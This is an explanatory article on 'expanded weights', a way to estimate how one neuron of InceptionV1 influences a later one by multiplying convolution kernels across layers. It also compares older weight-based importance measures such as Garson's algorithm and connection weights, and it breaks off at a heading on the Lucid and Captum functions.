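# Expanded weights: multiplying weights across the layers of convolutional networks

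## InceptionV1 and the weights between its neurons

Expanded weights estimate how strongly one neuron in a neural network affects another neuron several layers later. A neural network does simple arithmetic in successive layers. Its weights are numbers, set by training, that determine how much each output of one layer counts towards the next. Researchers calculate expanded weights by multiplying the weights of successive layers together, treating any other operations between those layers as if they were also just multiplication and addition. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. It was published in the online journal Distill, in a series of articles that tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how one image classifier operates.

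They studied weights because the weights are the network's program. They compared a trained network to compiled software, whose instructions can all be inspected but weren't meant for people to read. Neuroscientists who map the connections between brain cells still don't learn whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly, while anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read this from the weights. Even so, few researchers had looked at weights past the first layer. First-layer weights are easy to draw as small pictures because they attach directly to the red, green and blue of the image, whereas deeper weights connect one unlabelled neuron to another.

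InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, is an image classifier. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as an entry to that year's ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Seven versions of the network, with their predictions averaged, won the classification contest. Their combined top five guesses missed the right category for 6.67% of the images. The network is small, with published layer sizes that add up to about 6.8 million parameters.

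### What a convolution computes

Most of the arithmetic in InceptionV1 is convolution. The output of a layer is a stack of grids, one per channel, and each cell of a grid corresponds to a region of the image. A convolutional filter is a small block of weights that covers, for example, 5 by 5 cells across every channel of the previous layer. The network places the filter over one patch, multiplies each value in the patch by the corresponding weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and writes the sum into one cell of the output. It then slides the filter along and repeats. Each filter produces one grid, so a layer with 96 filters has 96 output channels.

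Since the weights are the same at every position, a channel is a single detector applied across the image. People who study InceptionV1 usually call the whole channel a neuron, although strictly speaking each cell of the grid is a separate unit.

Written out, the value of output neuron $j$ at position $(x, y)$ is

$$h^{\text{out}}_j(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_i \sum_{\Delta x, \Delta y} W[\Delta x, \Delta y, i, j]\; h^{\text{in}}_i(x+\Delta x,\, y+\Delta y)\Big)$$

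where $b_j$ is the bias and $i$ runs over the input neurons. The array $W$, the weight tensor, has four parts to its shape: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel, output channel. Fixing the last two picks out one pair of neurons, and what remains is a small grid of numbers that shows how the input neuron counts at each place around the output neuron's position. For a 5×5 convolution the grid has 25 entries. (The convolution of mathematics textbooks flips the filter before sliding it. Convolutional networks do not, as Georgia Tech lecture slides point out, so an offset to the left in the tensor is an offset to the left in the image.)

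After the sum comes ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. It acts like a gate that multiplies the sum by 1 when the neuron fires and by 0 when it does not. Without a step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and depth would add nothing.

Because a ReLU's output is never negative, the sign of a weight shows whether the input neuron excites or inhibits the output neuron. When the input neuron fires at some offset, a positive weight there raises the output neuron's sum and a negative weight lowers it. The size of the weight is how much the sum changes per unit of input. It doesn't show how often the input neuron fires or whether the change is enough to make the output neuron fire.

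### From conv2d0 to mixed5b

The layer names below come from Lucid, a software library for visualizing neural networks, and the sizes from the original paper.

| Layer | Grid | Neurons | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 112×112 | 64 | 7×7 convolution, moving two pixels at a time |
| maxpool0 | 56×56 | 64 | 3×3 max pooling |
| conv2d1 | 56×56 | 64 | 1×1 convolution |
| conv2d2 | 56×56 | 192 | 3×3 convolution |
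| maxpool1 | 28×28 | 192 | 3×3 max pooling |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | 28×28 | 256, 480 | four parallel branches each |
| maxpool4 | 14×14 | 480 | 3×3 max pooling |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14×14 | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 | four parallel branches each |
| maxpool10 | 7×7 | 832 | 3×3 max pooling |
| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7×7 | 832, 1,024 | four parallel branches each |

After mixed5b, the network averages each channel over its grid, and a final linear layer turns the 1,024 averages into scores for the 1,000 categories.

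Max pooling has no weights. At each position it keeps only the largest value in a 3×3 window of one channel. In the table's pooling layers, the window moves two cells at a time, which halves the height and width of the grid. The numbering of these layers jumps from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 10 because it also counts the pooling step inside each mixed layer.

A mixed layer (the paper's term is an Inception module) passes the same input through four parallel branches. The first is a 1×1 convolution, which combines the channels at each position separately. The second applies a 1×1 convolution and then a 3×3 one, and the third applies a 1×1 convolution and then a 5×5 one. The fourth max-pools the input over 3×3 windows, without shrinking the grid, and then applies a 1×1 convolution. The layer stacks the four outputs into one list of channels, so the 256 neurons in mixed3a are 64 from the 1×1 branch,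 128 from the 3×3 branch, 32 from the 5×5 branch and 32 from the pooling branch.

The 1×1 convolutions in front of the larger ones are bottleneck layers, which save computation by reducing the number of channels. On the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, the bottleneck reduces 192 channels to 16, and the 5×5 convolution turns those into 32 neurons. The first step takes 3,072 weights and the second takes 12,800. A 5×5 convolution straight from 192 channels to 32 would need 153,600, about ten times as many as the two steps combined.

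Each bottleneck also ends in a ReLU. Szegedy and colleagues state that all the reduction and projection layers use rectified linear activation, and they count the extra non-linearity as a second benefit of the design.

Early in the network, there is also local response normalization, which divides a neuron's output by a quantity that grows with the squared outputs of neighbouring channels at the same position. Strong activity in those channels therefore reduces the neuron's output. In the copy of the network that MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, keeps online, the normalization window spans five channels. The original paper's table of layers omits this operation, but its full diagram shows it in two places, right after maxpool0 and between conv2d2 and maxpool1.

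So "adjacent" is a loose term here. Most researchers list mixed3a directly after conv2d2, with only a pooling layer between them. But a signal from conv2d2 passes through a normalization, a max pool and a bottleneck's ReLU before it reaches a neuron on mixed3a's 5×5 branch.

### Names for neurons

Interpreting a grid of weights between neuron 89 of one layer and neuron 345 of another requires knowing what the two neurons respond to. The usual tool is feature visualization. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert started from an image of random noise, computed how each pixel would have to change for a chosen neuron to fire more, changed the pixels a little in that direction, and repeated. Without further constraints, this procedure produces high-frequency static that excites the neuron strongly but has no recognizable content. They got recognizable pictures by discouraging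 such patterns, for instance by randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image between steps, so that only patterns that survive small movements could build up.

The optimized images serve as names for the neurons. Voss and colleagues compared them to the variable names an engineer makes up while reverse engineering a compiled program, and in diagrams of weights they often used the image in place of the neuron's number. An optimized image has an advantage over photographs that make the neuron fire, because everything in it is there because it raised the neuron's activity, while a photograph also contains things unrelated to why the neuron fired.

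The names can be wrong or too narrow. Optimizing an image to activate neuron 143 of mixed4a produces a picture that resembles the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several different images at once, some had no eyes, which showed that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture. It also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Other neurons can't be given a single name. Neuron 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A weight into or out of one is hard to interpret because it applies to everything the neuron responds to.

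Once the neurons have names, some weights are immediately understandable. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Distill series, examined neurons in mixed3b that detect curves at particular orientations. Each receives input from simpler curve detectors earlier in the network. The 5×5 grid of weights between an early and a late detector of the same orientation has strong positive weights along the arc of the curve and small negative or zero weights around them. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc. The simplest interpretation is that the late neuron fires when short curve segments line up into a longer curve, and that segments bending the wrong way reduce its activation.

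### Connections that no stored weight describes

The curve detectors sit behind a bottleneck, so their direct weights (the trained weights between a neuron and the layer it takes input from) connect them to 32 compressed channels rather than to the early curve detectors. Olah and colleagues therefore calculated that 5×5 grid, which is not in the network's files, by multiplying the bottleneck's weights by those of the 5×5 convolution. They noted that this ignores one ReLU.

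*Branch Specialization* (2021), another article in the series, reports that neurons of one kind tend to gather on one branch, most visibly on the small 5×5 branches. All 30 of the curve-related neurons in mixed3b are on its 5×5 branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons; the odds of that happening by chance are below one in $10^{20}$. In mixed3a, all nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white from colour are on the 5×5 branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) confirmed the pattern for curves with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express a layer's activity as a longer list of features, few of them active at once. So some of the families of neurons that researchers understood best get their input only through bottlenecks. According to Voss and colleagues, bottleneck channels are often polysemantic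 because so much information has to fit into so few of them. As a result, the direct weights into these neurons, though exact, often can't be interpreted.

The same problem arises between neurons that are further apart than those on either side of a bottleneck. Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit for recognizing dog heads that spans four layers, with separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. Their definition of a circuit allows connections only between neurons in adjacent layers, so no single weight shows what an early fur or edge detector contributes to the head detector at the end of the circuit. Finding that contribution requires combining the weights along every path between the two. A path is one route from the source (the earlier neuron) to the target (the later one) through particular neurons in between.

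A neuron in conv2d2 connects to a curve detector in mixed3b through 412,672 paths, not counting different positions on the grid. Each path goes through one of mixed3a's 256 neurons and then one of 32 bottleneck channels. There are 96 ways to reach each mixed3a neuron on the 3×3 branch, one for each bottleneck channel on that branch. The total adds up the paths through all of mixed3a's branches.

### Three meanings of influence

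"The influence of the source on the target" can mean any of three quantities, which can differ, so we need to define it before combining any weights.

The gradient is how much the target changes per small change in the source, for one input image. If $s$ is the source's activity and $t$ the target's, the gradient is $\partial t / \partial s$ evaluated on that image. Because it is a local slope, it may poorly predict the effect of a large change in the source.

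The expected gradient is that slope averaged over many images. It is useful for describing the connection in general with a single number, but a source that excites the target on half the images and inhibits it equally on the rest appears to have no influence.

Ablation means removing the source and measuring what changes. In the simplest version, the researcher sets $s$ to zero, runs the rest of the network again, and records how much $t$ changes. Unlike a gradient, this depends on how active the source was. If the source had zero activation on an image, removing it changes nothing, even if the gradient is large.

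In a network with no non-linear steps, multiplied weights settle all three. Suppose a source feeds two intermediate neurons with weights 2 and −1, and these feed the target with weights 3 and 4. The path through the first intermediate neuron multiplies to 3 × 2 = 6, the path through the second to 4 × (−1) = −4, and together

$$t = 3(2s) + 4(-s) = 2s.$$

The gradient is 2 on every image, because only $s$ in the formula depends on the image, so its average over any set of images is also 2. If the source has activity 5 on some image, setting it to zero lowers the target by exactly 10, the multiplied weight times the removed activity. Biases and other sources would add their own terms to $t$ without changing these results.

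The same holds for layers of any width. If a matrix $A$ holds the weights from the sources to the intermediate neurons and $B$ those from the intermediate neurons to the targets, then $t = B(As) = (BA)s$, and the entry of $BA$ for a given source and target is the sum, over all intermediate neurons, of the products along each path:

$$(BA)_{ki} = \sum_j B_{kj} A_{ji}.$$

The same rule applies to convolutions, with an added sum over offsets. But if the two intermediate neurons in the small example have ReLUs, the second one stays at zero for any positive $s$. The target then rises by 6 for each unit of the source, although the multiplied weight is still 2.

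## Multiplying weights to measure influence, 1991 to 2019

Both multiplied weights and this problem with them are much older than the work on InceptionV1. In the 1990s and early 2000s, business analysts, hydrologists and ecologists increasingly used neural networks to make predictions from a modest number of measurements, for example to predict river flow from recent rainfall. A typical network had one hidden layer of neurons between the inputs and the output. The predictions were often good but came without explanations, so people tried to work out from the weights which inputs mattered.

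### Garson's algorithm

In 1991 G. David Garson published a rule for this in the magazine AI Expert. For every path from an input through a hidden neuron to the output, the rule multiplies the absolute values of the two weights. It also divides by the total absolute weight entering the hidden neuron, so that the inputs share out each hidden neuron's influence between them. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, give a formula that simplifies to

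$$G_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j |v_j|}\sum_j |v_j|\,\frac{|w_{ji}|}{\sum_m |w_{jm}|}$$

where $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden neuron $j$, and $v_j$ is the weight from that neuron to the output. The results for all the inputs add up to 1.

We can illustrate Garson's algorithm by adding a second input, $x_2$, to the network from the end of the last section, whose two intermediate neurons we call A and B. The first input, $x_1$, still has weight 2 into A and −1 into B, and $x_2$ has weight 1 into each. The output weights are 3 for A and 4 for B. Two thirds of the absolute weight entering A comes from $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets 2 of A's 3 units and $x_2$ gets 1. Each input gets 2 of B's 4 units. The totals are 4 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so the algorithm gives $x_1$ 57% of the importance and $x_2$ 43%.

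Published versions of the rule differ. Kingston, Maier and Lambert's *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* describes one that multiplies the weights before computing the shares. The output weight then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so a hidden neuron that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it.

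### Keeping the signs

Absolute values hide opposition between paths. In the example, $x_1$ raises the output through A and lowers it through B, and Garson's algorithm counts both as importance. The connection-weight method multiplies the raw weights instead and adds up the products:

$$C_i = \sum_j v_j w_{ji}$$

For $x_1$ this is 2, as before, and for $x_2$ it is 3 + 4 = 7, so the two rules rank the inputs in opposite orders. The connection weight equals an entry of the matrix product $BA$ in the last section, and it extends to deeper networks in the same way. In the R package NeuralNetTools, the function for the signed rule accepts several hidden layers, while the function for Garson's algorithm accepts only one.

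The method is usually credited to the ecologist Julian Olden and colleagues, but the signed sum of products was in use earlier. Mak and Blanning attribute a version of it, scaled by a total over all inputs, to Yoon and colleagues. Mak and Blanning tried several measures on a network that predicted whether a firm should launch a product, using judgments from 36 business students. Of the seven inputs, Yoon's rule and Garson's both ranked the firm's position in its industry first, but Yoon's ranked the cost of developing the market second, while Garson's ranked the firm's financial strength second. Three methods that didn't use neural networks all ranked expected growth in demand first. The comparison couldn't show which ranking was right because there was no independent measure of each input's importance.

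To address this, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) generated their own data in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. Since they had defined the numerical relationships between the inputs and the output, they knew the true order of importance. They applied the methods that ecologists commonly used and compared each estimated ranking with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's algorithm, the most popular in ecology, did worst. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly.

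Later simulations gave mixed results. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, scrambled the inputs one at a time and measured how much the predictions worsened. This method did at least as well as connection weights on their simulated data. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most earlier comparisons had methodological flaws and ran a simulation designed to avoid them, in which Garson's algorithm outperformed connection weights in every sample. A high score on one family of simulated datasets is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another network.

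There is a reason to expect such disagreement. Mak and Blanning had pointed out that both rules leave out part of the chain from input to output. The weight $w_{ji}$ is the rate at which the hidden neuron's sum changes with the input, and $v_j$ is the rate at which the output's sum changes with the hidden neuron. Between them is the hidden neuron's activation function, which has a slope of its own. Their network used an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends, so a neuron with large weights on both sides may still pass on very little. They proposed to multiply each path by the neuron's average slope over the training data:

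$$\sum_j v_j\, \bar{\delta}_j\, w_{ji}$$

For a ReLU, $\bar{\delta}_j$ would be the fraction of inputs on which the neuron fires.

An experiment by Kingston and colleagues probably shows the effect of leaving the slope out. They generated a time series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, with weights of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus noise. They started with networks that received the previous 15 values and removed inputs in rounds. They kept an input only if its connection weight exceeded 95% of those from networks trained on shuffled targets, a test adapted from Olden and Jackson. The procedure correctly ended with the three real inputs and no hidden neurons. But an intermediate network still had all 15 inputs and two hidden neurons. Its connection weights for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which the formula does not use, were about 3.5, far above those for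 the real inputs.

Kingston and colleagues concluded that this larger network had learned the wrong relationship. But its prediction error was 0.542, against 0.544 for the small network, and their outputs nearly coincided on a graph. This would be very unlikely if the output rose by 3.5 for every unit of an irrelevant input. A hidden neuron may have been on a flat part of its activation function for most of the data, so that multiplying the weights greatly exaggerated its influence.

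### The absolute product as an upper bound

Absolute weights do have one advantage, which is that their product can never understate the gradient. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, proved this for networks of any depth. They wanted to find groups of inputs whose joint effect on the output is more than the sum of separate effects, and for that they needed to know how much each hidden neuron matters to the output. Their measure, which they say was inspired by Garson's algorithm, multiplies the absolute values of all the weight matrices above the neuron's layer $\ell$:

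$$\mathbf{z}^{(\ell)} = |\mathbf{w}^y|^\top\, |\mathbf{W}^{(L)}|\, |\mathbf{W}^{(L-1)}| \cdots |\mathbf{W}^{(\ell+1)}|$$

Here $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $\mathbf{W}^{(k)}$ holds the weights into layer $k$, and $\mathbf{w}^y$ holds the weights from the last hidden layer to the output $y$. The $i$-th entry of $\mathbf{z}^{(\ell)}$ is the sum, over all paths from neuron $i$ to the output, of the product of absolute weights along the path. Unlike Garson's algorithm, this method doesn't turn the results into shares.

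The proof starts from the chain rule of calculus. The gradient of the output with respect to neuron $i$, whose activity is $h_i^{(\ell)}$, is also a sum over paths, but with the slope $\dot\phi$ of every neuron on the way included:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_i^{(\ell)}} = \sum_{j_{\ell+1},\dots,j_L} w^y_{j_L}\,\dot\phi_{j_L}\,W^{(L)}_{j_L,\,j_{L-1}}\,\dot\phi_{j_{L-1}}\cdots\dot\phi_{j_{\ell+1}}\,W^{(\ell+1)}_{j_{\ell+1},\,i}$$

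The absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so replacing every term with its absolute value gives a number at least as large as the gradient's size. The theorem assumes that no activation function is steeper than 1, so each $|\dot\phi|$ is at most 1 and removing it never makes a term smaller. The sum that remains is exactly $z_i^{(\ell)}$. A ReLU has no defined slope at zero, so Tsang and colleagues replace it with a sequence of smooth functions that approach it and are also never steeper than 1.

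Because the bound holds for every input, it also limits the effect of large changes. If neuron $i$ has activity 5, setting it to zero changes the output by at most $5z_i$. The signed product doesn't provide such a bound. For $x_1$ it is 2, but the gradient is 6 when only A fires. The absolute product is 10, which is a valid bound but higher than necessary, since the gradient is never larger than 6 in size. It is too high because the paths through A and B have opposite signs and the bound adds their absolute values. Between neurons joined by hundreds of thousands of paths, as in InceptionV1, the bound could be very loose.

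Even a loose bound can rank neurons usefully. Tsang and colleagues scored each pair of inputs by multiplying the smaller of the pair's two absolute weights at each neuron in the first hidden layer by that neuron's $z$, then summing over the neurons. On ten artificial functions with known interactions, the scores separated real pairs from false ones with an average AUC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Additive Groves, a much slower method based on regression trees, averaged 0.87. The networks had four hidden layers, and a penalty on large weights during training suppressed unimportant paths, which would tend to tighten the bound. The score relies heavily on the first layer's weights, so the result doesn't show how accurate $z$ is alone.

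### Measuring slopes on real inputs

A researcher who has data as well as weights can calculate the slopes rather than ignore them or assume their worst-case values. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2022) traces work on this approach back to at least 1995. The method calculates the gradient of the output with respect to each input for every example in a dataset, then summarizes the results. Besides the mean, the NeuralSens software reports the standard deviation, which can reveal effects that cancel out in the mean. This approach takes extra computing time, which increases with the size of the network and the dataset.

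In the small example, suppose the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and A and B are ReLUs without biases. Then A always fires, and B fires only when $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$, which is half the time.

| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Garson's algorithm | 57% | 43% |
| Sum of absolute products | 10 | 7 |
| Sum of signed products | 2 | 7 |
| Gradient when A and B both fire | 2 | 7 |
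| Gradient when only A fires | 6 | 3 |
| Average gradient | 4 | 5 |

The signed products give the correct gradient for half of the inputs and the wrong order of importance for the other half. On average, $x_2$ matters slightly more. Mak and Blanning's correction gives the same averages, 4 and 5, because each path contains only one slope when the network has one hidden layer and a plain weighted sum at the output. In deeper networks, a path contains several slopes, and the average of their product generally differs from the product of their averages.

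Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, applied the average gradient to neurons inside an image classifier. They split the network into a lower part $h$, which turns an image $\mathbf{x}$ into the activities $\mathbf{z}$ of some internal layer, and an upper part $g$, which turns those activities into the quantity to be explained. The distributional influence of neuron $j$ is

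$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(\mathbf{x})} P(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x}$$

where $P$ is a distribution of images that the researcher chooses. With a single image, it is the ordinary gradient. With all the pictures of cats, it describes how the neuron affects the network's treatment of cats in general. The quantity to be explained is also a choice, and may for instance be the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". Nothing in the definition prevents it from being the activity of a later neuron, which would make $\chi_j$ the expected gradient between a source and a target.

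They tested the measure on VGG16, another ImageNet classifier. For each of five randomly chosen categories, they kept only the most influential neurons, both positive and negative, in a layer of 4,096, set the rest to zero, and checked how many images of the category the network still recognized. For pelicans, the share rose from 65% in the full network to 95%, and for chainsaws from 14% to 71%. Choosing the most active neurons instead gave only 79% and 21%. None of these versions mistook another category for the one being tested. They tuned the number of neurons to keep for the best result, which inflates the scores of both methods, but the comparison supports the idea that a neuron can be very active without contributing much to the output.

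### Summit's influence graphs

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) measured influence in InceptionV1 using activations instead of gradients. It introduced an interactive tool that draws a graph of the channels most important to each ImageNet category and the connections between them. In the graph for the tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with, one neuron responds to hands holding fish and gets input from neurons for scales, people and fish.

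To measure a connection on one image, Summit convolves the source channel's grid of activations with the slice of the filter that links it to the target channel. This gives the source's contribution to the target's sum at each position, and the largest contribution is the influence. For each target, Summit records the five sources with the highest influence, then counts how often each source is among the five across all images in a category. Those counts are the weights of the graph's connections.

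Because the calculation uses real activations, a source that is inactive on an image contributes nothing, however large its weights. But taking the largest value favours excitation. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so if all the weights in a slice are negative, the largest contribution can't be above zero, and a strongly inhibitory source will rarely rank in the top five.

In the branches of InceptionV1's mixed layers, a bottleneck sits between the source and the target, so Hohman and colleagues also had to join the two connections on each route. They did this by taking the smaller of the two weights. If a source is on a bottleneck channel's list for 300 images, and that channel is on the target's list for 200, the joined connection gets a weight of 200. The two sets of images may not overlap, so both connections were in the top five on at most 200 images, and possibly on none.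 The joined weight also does not show how much of the bottleneck channel's activity came from the source, or whether a second route through another bottleneck channel opposes the first.

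## How expanded weights are defined and computed

Expanded weights join connections by multiplying them, and require no images. Summit instead measured connections on images and joined two of them across a bottleneck by taking the smaller of their counts. *Visualizing Weights* doesn't give a formula for expanded weights, but one follows from the arithmetic of convolutions.

### Adding up pairs of offsets

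Suppose that one convolution directly follows another, with no ReLU in between. Let $U$ be the weights from source channel $i$ to intermediate channel $j$, and $V$ the weights from intermediate channel $j$ to target channel $k$. To keep the notation short, a single letter stands for both the horizontal and the vertical part of a position or an offset. Leaving out the biases, the intermediate and target activities are

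$$m_j(q) = \sum_i \sum_a U[a,i,j]\; s_i(q+a), \qquad t_k(p) = \sum_j \sum_b V[b,j,k]\; m_j(p+b).$$

Substituting the first equation into the second turns the source's position into $p + a + b$. All pairs of offsets with the same total lead to the same source cell, so their products add up:

$$E[c,i,k] = \sum_j \sum_{a+b=c} U[a,i,j]\; V[b,j,k]$$

This is the expanded weight from source channel $i$, at offset $c$, to target channel $k$. It is the matrix product $BA$ from before with an added sum over offsets. The target's activity is now a single weighted sum of source activities,

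$$t_k(p) = \sum_i \sum_c E[c,i,k]\; s_i(p+c),$$

and $E$ has the same four-part shape as a stored weight tensor. The intermediate biases only add a constant to the target, so they don't affect $E$. If there is a third layer, the same formula combines $E$ with that layer's weights, and so on for any number of layers.

A one-dimensional example has one source channel, one target channel and two intermediate channels, A and B. All the kernels are three cells wide, with offsets −1, 0 and 1. The source connects to A with weights [1, 0, −1], and A connects to the target with weights [1, 1, 1]. For B, the corresponding weights are [0, 1, 0] and [0, 2, 0].

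| Offset of the source cell | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Paths through B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expanded weight | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

At each position, A calculates the source's activity one cell to the left minus its activity one cell to the right, and the target adds up A's values at three neighbouring positions. The zero in the middle of A's row comes from two paths that cancel. On one path, the target reads A one cell to the right, and A reads the source one cell to the left, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. The other path goes left and then right, so its product is 1 × (−1) = −1. B copies the source, and the target adds this copy twice.

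Combining kernels this way works like multiplying polynomials. The entries in A's row are the coefficients of $(1 - x^2)(1 + x + x^2) = 1 + x - x^3 - x^4$. Combining two filters also brings back the flip from textbook convolution, which convolutional networks otherwise leave out.

### How far the combined kernel extends

Two kernels, each three cells wide, combine into one five cells wide. In general, widths $k_1$ and $k_2$ give a width of $k_1 + k_2 - 1$, so two 5×5 convolutions in a row are equivalent to a 9×9 one.

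The entries of the combined kernel are sums of different numbers of products. Only one pair of offsets leads to each corner of the 9×9 grid, while 25 pairs lead to its centre. If all the weights were independent random numbers with an average of zero and the same spread, the typical size of an entry would grow with the square root of the number of products, making the centre about five times as large as the corners. So a grid of expanded weights that fades from the centre towards the edges isn't, on its own, evidence that the network learned such a pattern.

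Layers that move more than one cell at a time widen the kernel further, because one step on the layer's output grid covers several cells of its input grid. Engineers call the size of the move the stride. If the first layer has stride $s_1$, the condition on offsets becomes $a + s_1 b = c$. For several layers, numbered from source to target, the total width on the source's grid is

$$K = 1 + \sum_{\ell} (k_\ell - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{\ell-1}.$$

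The last layer's stride doesn't appear in this formula because it affects the spacing between neighbouring target cells, but not how much of the source each one covers.

The kernel sizes and strides published by Szegedy and colleagues give the following widths for a route from conv2d2, through the 5×5 branch of mixed3a, to a neuron on the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

| Step | Kernel | Stride | Total width on conv2d2's grid |
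|---|---|---|---|
| maxpool1 | 3×3 | 2 | 3 |
| mixed3a bottleneck | 1×1 | 1 | 3 |
| mixed3a 5×5 convolution | 5×5 | 1 | 11 |
| mixed3b bottleneck | 1×1 | 1 | 11 |
| mixed3b 5×5 convolution | 5×5 | 1 | 19 |

The routes through mixed3a's other branches are narrower, 11 cells wide through the 1×1 branch and 15 through the 3×3 or pooling branch, so the outermost expanded weights come only from the 5×5 branch. With 192 source channels, each target neuron has 19 × 19 × 192 = 69,312 expanded weights. The 96 neurons on the target branch have about 6.7 million in total, nearly as many as InceptionV1 has parameters.

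### The rank limit from a bottleneck

Between mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, the combined kernel is only 5×5, because the bottleneck is a 1×1 convolution. The bottleneck compresses mixed3a's 256 channels to 32, and the 5×5 convolution turns those into 96 neurons. Since the only offset in the bottleneck is zero, the formula reduces to

$$E[c,i,k] = \sum_{j=1}^{32} U[i,j]\; V[c,j,k].$$

The network stores 8,192 weights for the first step and 76,800 for the second, a total of 84,992. Multiplying them produces 256 × 25 × 96 = 614,400 expanded weights, about seven times as many, but these contain no additional information.

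Rank, the maximum number of linearly independent columns in a matrix, makes this more precise. We can arrange the expanded weights as a matrix with 256 rows, one per source neuron, and 2,400 columns, one for each combination of target neuron and offset. That matrix is the product of a 256×32 matrix and a 32×2,400 matrix, so its rank is at most 32. Each of its columns is a weighted sum of the 32 columns of the first matrix, which hold the weights into the bottleneck channels. The weights of a direct 5×5 convolution from mixed3a, arranged the same way, could have a rank as high as 256.

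The expanded weights therefore can't vary independently. Changing one of the bottleneck's weights during training can change all 2,400 expanded weights from that source neuron. So an expanded weight between two neurons may be large because another connection through the same bottleneck channel is useful to the network.

This limit also holds for the real branch, with the bottleneck's ReLU included, because the branch receives only 32 weighted sums of mixed3a's activity at each position. That activity could change in at least 256 − 32 = 224 independent directions without altering any of those sums, and so without affecting the branch. The limit is looser on the 3×3 branch of mixed3b, where the bottleneck has 128 channels.

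### Getting the product from a gradient

Multiplying the stored weights is easy for one bottleneck but awkward for longer connections. Mixed3a alone has six weight tensors spread over four branches, and multiplying them by hand means finding each one in the network's files and lining up kernels of different sizes. Voss and colleagues generally used gradients instead, since the software that trains neural networks can already calculate them. They point out that this also works on an unfamiliar model, because researchers don't need to know which variable holds which weights.

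The procedure has four steps.

1. Replace every ReLU between the source and the target with a layer that passes on its input unchanged.
2. Replace every max-pooling layer with average pooling over the same windows.
3. Run an image through the modified network, select the target neuron's activation at the centre of its grid, and calculate its gradient with respect to every cell of the source layer.
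4. Crop the result to the width of the combined kernel.

The second step works because average pooling is a convolution. For a 3×3 window, it connects each channel to the same channel in the next layer with a weight of 1/9 at each of the nine offsets, and to all other channels with a weight of zero. The formula for $E$ therefore applies to it as it does to any other layer.

Once only convolutions remain, the gradient is exactly the product of the weights. The target is a constant plus $\sum_i \sum_c E[c,i,k]\, s_i(p+c)$, and its derivative with respect to $s_i(p+c)$ is $E[c,i,k]$. This derivative doesn't depend on any activity, so it is the same for every image.

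Backpropagation, the usual algorithm for gradients, performs the multiplication from the target backwards. In the one-dimensional example, it begins with a 1 at the target's central cell. Going back through the second convolution gives 1 for each of the three cells of A and 2 for the central cell of B. Each of these then passes on its value, multiplied by the first convolution's weights:

| Intermediate cell | Gradient there | Passes to the source cells |
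|---|---|---|
| A at −1 | 1 | 1 at −2, −1 at 0 |
| A at 0 | 1 | 1 at −1, −1 at 1 |
| A at 1 | 1 | 1 at 0, −1 at 2 |
| B at 0 | 2 | 2 at 0 |

Adding up the values that arrive at each source cell gives [1, 1, 2, −1, −1] again. If a layer has several branches, the algorithm follows all of them and adds the results in the same way.

One backward pass gives the expanded weights from every source neuron to one target neuron, so the 96 neurons on mixed3b's 5×5 branch require 96 passes. A forward pass is a quicker way to find everything that one source neuron affects. Raising the source by 1 at a single cell of the linear network changes each target neuron around it by the expanded weight between them. The resulting pattern is a mirror image of the expanded weights because it is centred on the source rather than the target.

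Using the central activation avoids the edges of the grid. When a filter extends past the edge, the network fills the missing cells with zeros, which removes any path through them. The gradient equals the full product only if every path fits on the grid. From mixed4a to mixed4e, for example, four 5×5 convolutions in a row make a kernel 17 cells wide, but the grid is only 14×14. The gradient then lacks the outermost weights, and some of the remaining weights are missing paths that would leave the grid and return.

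### The functions in Lucid and Captum

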